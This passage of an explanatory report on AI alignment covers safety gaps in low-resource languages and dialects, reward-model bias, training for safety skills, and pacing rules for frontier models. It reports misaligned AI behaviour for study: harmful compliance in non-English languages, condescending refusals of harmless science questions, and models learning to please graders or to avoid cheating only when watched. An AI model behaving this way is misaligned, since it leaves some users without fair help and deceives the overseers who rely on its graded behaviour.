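| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they weren't just confused and refusing at random. All three models date from 2024, and the large differences between them suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce the problem.

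Training on human feedback can widen the gap. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that this training cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. If a model gave harmful answers to 40 of 100 test requests in each kind of language before training, it would give 22 in the high-resource language and 32 in the low-resource one afterwards.

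Stronger models have smaller accuracy gaps between languages. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on reading and maths questions from PISA, the international school tests, using official translations into 43 languages. When the models reasoned at length, their scores ranged from 88% to 100%. Claude got 100% in English, 93.6% in Kazakh and 88% in Greek. There were only 25 questions, so always missing one of them in a given language would lower the score by four percentage points. Few of the 43 languages are among those with the least text online.

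In an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 96.8% of its English result in Hindi, 89.8% in Swahili and 80.3% in Yoruba on a test of general knowledge. If it answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, it would have answered about 72% correctly in Yoruba. The weakest model in the same table scored 52.7% of its English result in Yoruba, so people who use a cheaper model may see a much wider gap between languages.

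### Fluency, dialect and education

People who write in English can also get worse answers because of how they write. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency and gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open models. They rated each request from 1 to 4 on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. On most of these scales, a one-point difference between requests was associated with a difference of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, which was measured on a five-point scale.

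By comparison, a model ten times larger gained only about 0.21 points. At the upper end, a drop of one and a half points in fluency therefore has the same effect as switching to a model a tenth of the size. The models seldom copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did mirror weak organisation and a limited vocabulary. This is a problem for people who want help with an important letter because their English is poor. Part of the gap may arise because less fluent requests contain less information, and even a perfectly fair model couldn't supply what is missing.

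*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on questions in standard American English and on the same questions in other dialects. Among questions that a model got right in the standard version, accuracy in Singaporean and African American English fell by 5 to 16 points on a yes-or-no test and by 7 to 20 points on MMLU. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of dialect, because a model that had guessed some answers correctly would lose points on any rewording, even one in standard English.

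The best-known results on education are older and come from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which put a short biography of the user before each question. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all gave less truthful answers to users with little education or limited English. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography, and many of the refusals were condescending. Claude also did markedly worse for users from Iran, while country made little difference to GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B if the user was highly educated.

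The questions covered ordinary science and general knowledge, so refusing to answer them was clearly a failure of alignment. But most of the biographies were caricatures written by a model, and real users rarely introduce themselves before asking a science question. Later models may also behave quite differently.

### Whose judgements train the reward model

Feedback seems to come disproportionately from enthusiasts. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. Daily users were more likely to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, and the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users or those who rate it. 63% were men, more than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and the researchers recruited some respondents on AI forums.

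Even a varied group of raters can't help if the developer looks only at average ratings. Frik and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated 21 models, and the average scores hid what minority groups preferred.

Reward models also judge some dialects less accurately. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated 1,843 test examples into African American Language, the variety of English the autocomplete study also used. On the translations, all 17 reward models they tested were worse at picking the answer people preferred, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When someone asked in standard English for their partner's phone PIN, one reward model correctly preferred a refusal, but in the translated version it preferred an answer that gave out a PIN.

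The reward models also favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language, so training a chatbot with them could teach it to answer those users in mainstream English. The evidence that they score the dialect itself lower is weaker. They preferred mainstream English in the machine-translated examples, but those translations may have sounded unnatural. In earlier research, linguistics students who speak African American Language rated social media posts translated with one of the same tools only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On texts that people had written, 11 of the 17 reward models gave the African American Language version a higher average score.

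Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used seven reward models to score possible answers to 493 questions from US opinion surveys, then compared the scores with how 60 groups of people had answered. The models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67, and came closest to people in the American South with less formal education, so reward models don't simply reflect the opinions of wealthy or educated people. The match could be partly a statistical effect, because a reward model that scores all the answers about equally will look most like whichever group is most divided. Sharing a group's political opinions is also not the same as serving it well, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results for less educated users show.

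Feedback can also fail to show what a group wants when none of the available answers provides it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that expressed different values. For example, one answer to a grieving person might offer comfort from faith, while another might avoid religion. The English answers of 21 leading models covered only 41% of the preferences people showed. If all four answers in a comparison are secular, the developer can't learn from a religious user's choice that the user wanted something else.

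### Do the gaps come from lost users?

These measurements are consistent with Hashimoto and colleagues' loop, but they don't show that it caused the gaps. Showing that would require evidence that badly served groups leave, that the developer then gets less of their data, and that the next model serves them worse as a result. Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks these steps for groups of chatbot users across several model generations. The autocomplete experiment supports the claim that people leave, but it relies on what participants said they would do.

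Some user groups could get a less well aligned model because there is less pretraining text in their language, even if none of them stop using the model. Swahili had far less text online than English even before chatbots existed. Languages with less text online also tend to have fewer chatbot users, so a correlation between model quality and usage can't separate the two causes.

The amount of data doesn't fully explain why models do better in some languages than others. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) tested reading comprehension in 12 languages and found that English ranked only sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. It suggests that how models split text into tokens may also matter. Languages that need more tokens also cost more to use. Sapenov and Savelka found that accuracy tended to be lower in languages that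 cost more, with correlations of −0.48 for Claude and −0.34 for GPT.

Knowledge seems to transfer between languages better than safety training does. A model can learn a fact from English text and use it in a Swahili answer, which would help explain the high scores on the school tests. But *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, reports that models that have learned to refuse harmful requests in English may still comply in other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined the internals of models and found that requests in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the patterns associated with safety in English. If the loop matters at all, it may matter more for refusals and tone, which models learn largely in post-training, than for knowledge.

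The trend in Claude's scores is evidence against a strong loop. In Anthropic's table from October 2025, the weakest model's Yoruba score was 46.1% of its English score, and its Swahili score was 64.7%. In the later edition with Opus 4.1, the weakest model's scores were 52.7% and 78.3% of its English score. If lost users were the main influence, the gaps should have widened. But better pretraining may have outweighed the loop, and scores on exam questions don't measure how satisfied Yoruba speakers were. Anthropic has since moved to a different test that covers 42 languages, so its newest models' scores can't be compared with these.

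A developer could directly test whether a group's share of the feedback affects how well the model serves that group. It could train two copies of the same pretrained model on 100,000 ratings each, with Swahili speakers supplying 1% of the ratings for the first copy and 10% for the second. If the second copy were clearly better in Swahili, the larger share of feedback would be the cause, because both copies had the same pretraining.

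### Sampling more evenly

The simplest remedy is *stratified sampling*, in which the developer divides the data into groups and sets how much to take from each. Suppose a group supplied 2,000 of 100,000 ratings, and the developer wants the group's share to be 20%. It could keep those 2,000 and only 8,000 of the others, which throws away 90% of the data. It could instead weight the ratings, as in the meal-planning example, and count each of the group's ratings 12.25 times, but this also amplifies any mistakes in them. Neither option adds information about the group, so it usually makes sense to collect more data from it as well.

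Improving alignment in low-resource languages may not require many new examples. Aziz and colleagues added a small classifier that steers a model towards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and adjusted it with 32 examples of each kind in the target language. They measured success as the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. In low-resource languages, the method raised this difference from about 34 points to 54.5 without retraining the model. A large gap remains, since the models started at nearly 80 points or more in high-resource languages. But the result suggests that a company can improve a model's safety in a language like Yoruba without waiting for millions of conversations in it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses another approach that doesn't depend on users, generating safety examples from templates in 60 languages.

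Feedback from a particular group can also reveal faults that don't show up in an overall average. For example, Meta's character chatbots got much better at replying in Hindi after the team traced the problem to its reward model.

To learn people's preferences, a developer may first need to offer them more varied answers to choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers that represented diverse values, instead of sampling four answers independently. The share of sets with at least one answer that reflected traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that put economic and physical security first rose from 30% to 53%. Four training methods learned people's preferences better from these sets than from independently sampled answers, even when those came from 21 models. The team used this approach to collect a public dataset of 233,319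 comparisons from the same five countries.

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues show that a fairness rule which ignores why people leave can fail to stop a group from shrinking, or even speed up its decline. If Kazakh speakers were leaving because every answer cost them more than it cost English speakers, making the model equally accurate in both languages wouldn't keep them.

### Personalisation

Personalisation removes the conflict in the example with −1 and +1, because each group gets the answer it wants and has no reason to leave. It suits matters of taste, such as the length of a reply or whether to mention religion, but not facts or safety. A less educated user, for example, needs the same correct answer to a science question as anyone else.

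Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that giving a model a biography of the user often lowered its accuracy, and they worry that ChatGPT's memory could have a similar effect. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that a recent reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the request mentioned a white or male person. The reward model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the person described, so reinforcement learning with it would encourage tailoring whether or not the question called for it. Simple instructions may not fix such biases, because Elle found no evidence that prompting reward models to take a particular group's view overcame them.

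Models already vary their manner by language without being instructed to. Anthropic has found that Claude leans most towards warmth in Arabic and Hindi and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Hindi speakers may prefer the warmer manner, or they may be getting less careful criticism of their business plans. A developer could test whether the criticism is weaker by giving Claude the same flawed plan in Hindi and English and counting how often it points out the flaw in each.

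## How laboratories can direct training toward safety-relevant skills

A company that wants its models to have *safety-relevant skills*, meaning abilities that help make AI safer, usually has to train for them deliberately. These skills include alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), honest reporting of uncertainty, and defensive security work. Developers get little feedback on most of them. They get just as little from Hindi speakers who receive gentle comments on a flawed business plan, who may never complain because they don't know what criticism they missed.

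### Why ordinary use teaches these skills so little

Very few people work in alignment research, so requests for help with it are a tiny part of any company's logs. Companies also have little commercial reason to train models for this work, since few customers choose a chatbot for its ideas about alignment.

Uncertainty comes up far more often, but users' reactions can train the model not to express it. If the shopkeeper asks whether the yearly total is right when the receipts for March are missing, a chatbot that answers "yes" will probably please the shopkeeper more than one that explains why it can't be sure. Refusals have the same problem. Meta's team found that people seldom gave them hearts.

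Harm that a model prevents also goes unrecorded. If a coding agent closes a security hole before an attacker finds it, telemetry records only that the edit stayed in the code, as it would for a renamed button. If the agent overlooks the hole, the company will probably have replaced the model several times before someone breaks in.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT *safety summaries* to help it recognise dangers that only become clear over time, such as a risk of self-harm. In internal tests of everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so a company guided only by user satisfaction would have had no reason to build them.

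### Reserving prompts and rewards

The simplest way to train a skill that users rarely request is to reserve part of each training batch for it. If one request in 1,000 involves the skill, a batch of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the logs will contain about one example. A company that reserves 5% of each batch gets 50, which it can take from old logs or pay experts to write.

Reserving part of the reward is less reliable, because a popular but unsafe answer can still have the higher weighted total, as flattery did in the GPT-4o example. The company could give safety more weight, or it could use a gate, much like the one Han and colleagues suggested for hearts, so that an answer gets no reward unless it passes a safety check. But a gate makes the checker's mistakes more serious. If the checker often rejects harmless answers about medicines, the model will learn to avoid the subject.

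Some skills need an RL environment whose scoring makes honesty pay. For uncertainty, a standard choice is the *Brier score*. The model answers a question and states a probability $q$ that its answer is right. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$1-(q-y)^2$$

When the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

which is highest when $q = p$. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.76 on average if it states 60%, and only 0.60 if it claims to be certain. This works even if users dislike hearing about doubt, but it requires questions with known answers.

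Laboratories could build environments for other protective skills. They could hide a flaw in a working program and reward an agent for fixing it without breaking the program's tests. They could also train a hidden harmful behavior into a small model and reward an agent for discovering it. At the prices Barber and Denain reported, 1,000 such tasks would cost $200,000 to $2 million, which a large laboratory can easily afford. Graders are harder to write for research questions that nobody has answered yet.

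### What clinicians added to ChatGPT

Experts can supply the judgement that users' ratings lack. In October 2025, OpenAI described how it had used clinicians to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, covering psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. According to *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* (Becker's Behavioral Health), such conversations involve an estimated 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users. With the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in spring 2025, this would be 350,000 to 750,000 people.

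More than 170 mental health experts took part in OpenAI's work on how its model handles sensitive conversations. OpenAI used detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to describe these conversations and distinguish good replies from bad ones. It taught the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional care. Because real cases are rare, it also tested the model on deliberately difficult prompts. The updated model went into service on October 3, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

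OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of the company's standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the share of test replies that followed the rules. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Subject | Before | After | Fall in failures |
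|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependence | 50% | 97% | 94% |

Outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. These gains are smaller than the others, possibly because the comparison is with a different model. A model trained to follow written rules may also improve more on a test of those rules than in clinicians' judgment. All the figures measure what ChatGPT wrote, not whether more people got help.

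Still, this is a fairly strong example of a company improving a skill that users rarely call on. OpenAI found the problem in the conversations, and the clinicians decided what a good reply would be, which few people in a crisis could have done by clicking a thumbs-up.

### Giving defenders a head start

Security training is harder to direct toward defence, because finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. In October 2025, Anthropic said it had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find and repair vulnerabilities while avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers, such as writing malware. With ten attempts at each problem, the model solved 76.5% of Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, compared with 35.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released about seven months earlier. Some of that gain must have come from general progress, and the ability to solve hacking challenges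 is also useful to attackers.

A company has more control over who gets the skill first, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI with Daybreak Blue. Defenders can also supply unusually good training data. If a model reports 100 suspected flaws and a security team investigates them all, the company learns which were real and which patches worked. An ordinary programmer would check few of them. But business contracts usually rule out training on customers' data, so the company has to ask for permission as part of the arrangement.

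Companies can also automate some of the defenders' work. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal system to find *jailbreaks*, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The system would have to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people who earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks through the company's bug bounty programme. The goal applied to the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

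Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on October 6, almost three months early. Between April 20 and September 11, the company had compared its automated system with bug bounties on its biological weapons filters. Every jailbreak such a system finds can be used to train the filter, without waiting for an attacker to find it first. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and the same system would also be useful to an attacker.

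### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data instead of adding protective skills. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

The filtered models resisted later attempts to restore the knowledge, even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text containing it. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web.

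The method also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can leave out papers on making a virus more dangerous and still have a model that explains vaccines to patients, but leaving out knowledge of how software fails makes the model worse at repairing software.

### The argument for protective skills first

All these methods take effort that could go into skills customers pay for. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that the effort is worthwhile because people can bring forward some helpful uses of AI even if overall progress continues. Suppose models will be able to carry out a new kind of cyberattack in 12 months and to defend against it in 14, leaving the world exposed for two months. If a company brings the defence forward by three months, defenders will instead have a month to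 prepare before the attack becomes possible.

In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the other, AI helps people make models safe, evaluate risks and hold back development where necessary. Carlsmith wants the second loop to outpace the first or restrain it. He hopes for a period in which models can already help a great deal with safety but can't yet overpower the people supervising them.

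The argument depends on the two loops being separable. If training improves a model equally at safety research and capabilities research, it speeds up both.

### Can research skill serve safety alone?

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the best recent measurement of AI research skill, tests *experimental taste*, the ability to design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. A model gets one of eight open-ended research problems and plans experiments one after another. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them and reports the results. The test ends when the model has used 40 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip, or when 120 hours have passed.

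Sherburn measures taste by the compute needed to match an expert's score, so a model that needs half the compute has twice the expert's taste. Twenty-four human experts took part, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt on each problem was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, so it would need about 17 chip-hours where the best expert needed 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems.

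The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. This may be because extra compute adds little to the score late in a project, so a slightly better score corresponds to a large saving in compute.

All eight problems resemble work done at a leading AI laboratory, so a model that does well on them could help build its own successor. It could presumably also run better alignment experiments, since those take planning and interpretation too. But alignment researchers often have to decide which questions are worth asking, and no program can score that decision.

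Anthropic has published details of TASTE, a test of this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced safety researchers rated them. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to choose the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark about 77% of the time, whereas Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance.

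Opus 5.5 wasn't among the models tested, and choosing between proposals is a different task from running experiments. Still, the two results suggest that AI may currently help more with research that has a clear score. This would put safety at a disadvantage. Suppose a laboratory spends 10% of its research compute on safety, and AI makes capabilities research 2.3 times as efficient but safety research only 1.2 times. Safety's share of the useful work would fall to

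$$\frac{0.10 \times 1.2}{0.10 \times 1.2 + 0.90 \times 2.3} \approx 5.5\%$$

The laboratory would have to raise safety's share of compute to about 17.6% to bring safety back to 10% of the useful work. The figure of 1.2 is invented, but safety's share of the useful work falls whenever AI helps capabilities work more than safety work.

More compute may not be enough either. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of AI agents doing research, concludes that compute isn't the bottleneck and warns against relying on an automated reviewer alone. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what human researchers went on to publish. The agents matched people's broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This measure would penalise a good idea that no human had, but that probably explains only a little of the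 gap.

Better tests of safety-relevant skills could help, because laboratories can train models to do well on them. In a discussion of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a researcher who posts as djr describes asking models which follow-up experiments a paper's main claim requires. Models may remember published papers, so djr suggests checking what they can recall from a paper's title and author list. Guesses from a model trained before the paper came out would provide a baseline.

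But training on a good test of safety research may also make models better at research in general. One critic of *TASTE* objected that it was almost the same as a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could train towards. A defender replied that nobody knows how well training on one hard-to-check kind of research carries over to another, and that models would be much stronger by now if such transfer were easy. This reply also weakens the case for the benchmark, since training on 92 judgements might not carry over to other safety research either.

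A company probably can't train much research skill that is useful only for safety, but it can direct the skill toward safety work by giving safety teams more compute or earlier access to a new model.

### Models that work for their grader

Most of these methods reward a model for satisfying a grader, so the model may learn to satisfy the grader rather than to do the task. It would then behave safely when it expected the grader to approve of safety, but might behave differently when it didn't. An ordinary test can't detect this, because a model that has learned to satisfy the grader and one that has learned to do the task behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

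*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained models on artificial documents that changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards. In the documents, what the grader rewards conflicts with what users or developers want. For example, a model might learn that its grader rewards long reports but its users prefer short ones. The researchers then measured how often the model did what the grader rewards and how often it did what users or developers want.

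They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which trained for capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The result is weak evidence about models that also get safety training, but it suggests that reinforcement learning itself can teach a model to side with its grader.

The effect may not be universal. In December, vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and the effect didn't appear (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this result doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it does show that generalising from one run is risky.

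This habit, called *reward-seeking*, differs from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding task by writing the expected test results straight into the program, but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. The model hasn't cheated, so a developer who looks only at its code would have no reason to worry. If the model later works without a grader, it no longer has that reason to be honest.

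Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to explain why training makes such traits more common. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

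A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model can learn a trick that adds 1 point of reward in a spreadsheet environment and nothing elsewhere. It can also learn to work out what a grader rewards, which adds 0.3 points everywhere. If all training uses spreadsheets, the trick has the larger advantage. If the company spreads training evenly over ten environments, the trick's average advantage falls to 0.1, while working out what the grader rewards still adds 0.3. If each round multiplies a trait's odds by $e$ to the power of its average advantage, as in the earlier example of users selecting outputs, ten rounds of this mixed training multiply the odds of the trick by about 2.7 and the odds of working out what the grader rewards by about 20.

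A company that wants to add environments for safety needs variety so that a skill learned on planted software flaws carries over to real ones, but variety may also favour reward-seeking. The company could test for reward-seeking at several points during training, as Højmark and colleagues did, and change the environments if it increases. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers suggests that the same method could be used to study sycophancy.

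### Fourteen days before a model can help build the next

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on the capabilities of future models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The rule, which the company calls an experiment, is mainly meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better versions of themselves.

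The wait applies only to capabilities research, so it also affects which skills benefit first. Safety researchers could use the new model from the first day. If experimental efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a 14-day lead would give them a model about 11% more efficient than the one capabilities researchers were using. If efficiency instead follows the slower trend in final scores, the advantage would be about 2%. In practice, models improve in jumps, so the safety team would have a large advantage for two weeks and none afterwards.

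In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to include such a speed limit, starting at 60 to 90 days. On the three-month trend, that wait would make the safety researchers' model roughly 60% to 100% more efficient. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the shorter period as a sign of the competitive pressure on Anthropic, which may lengthen the wait over time.

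The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays, with wide uncertainty:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

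The estimates assume that a company applies the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland's group expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait as useful practice but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even with AI helping on safety.

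Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic has also moved more than 100 specialists to safety, alignment, security and monitoring, many of them from teams that build and run its models. This move may direct training more than the delay does, because these people can write environments and graders for skills that no customer has requested.

### What outsiders can check

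Anyone can test whether a released model reports its uncertainty honestly or repairs planted security flaws, but it's much harder to check how a company uses a model it hasn't released. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked how anyone could tell that the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished training one set of models and had other uses for its computers. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a deception.

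*Embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees, could see which teams used a new model in its first 14 days if they had the right records. Anthropic has given such access to six people from METR. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

They would still need clear definitions. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and the same work can serve two purposes. Suppose a safety team uses the new model to speed up its experiment software on the third day, and the capabilities team uses that software on the fifteenth. The company has kept to the rule, but capabilities research has still gained from those 12 days. Amodei acknowledges that AI companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, and that it is difficult to decide where to draw the line.

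Competition limits how far any company will go alone, because the leading US companies are, according to Amodei, rarely more than a few months apart. He argues that competition can also improve safety, and calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Employees' preferences could therefore make up for some of the missing customer demand for safety.

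In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's proposals, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this effect but objects that Anthropic also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz also worries that applicants may praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals could then copy the practices that sound best in an interview, whether or not they reduce risk the most.
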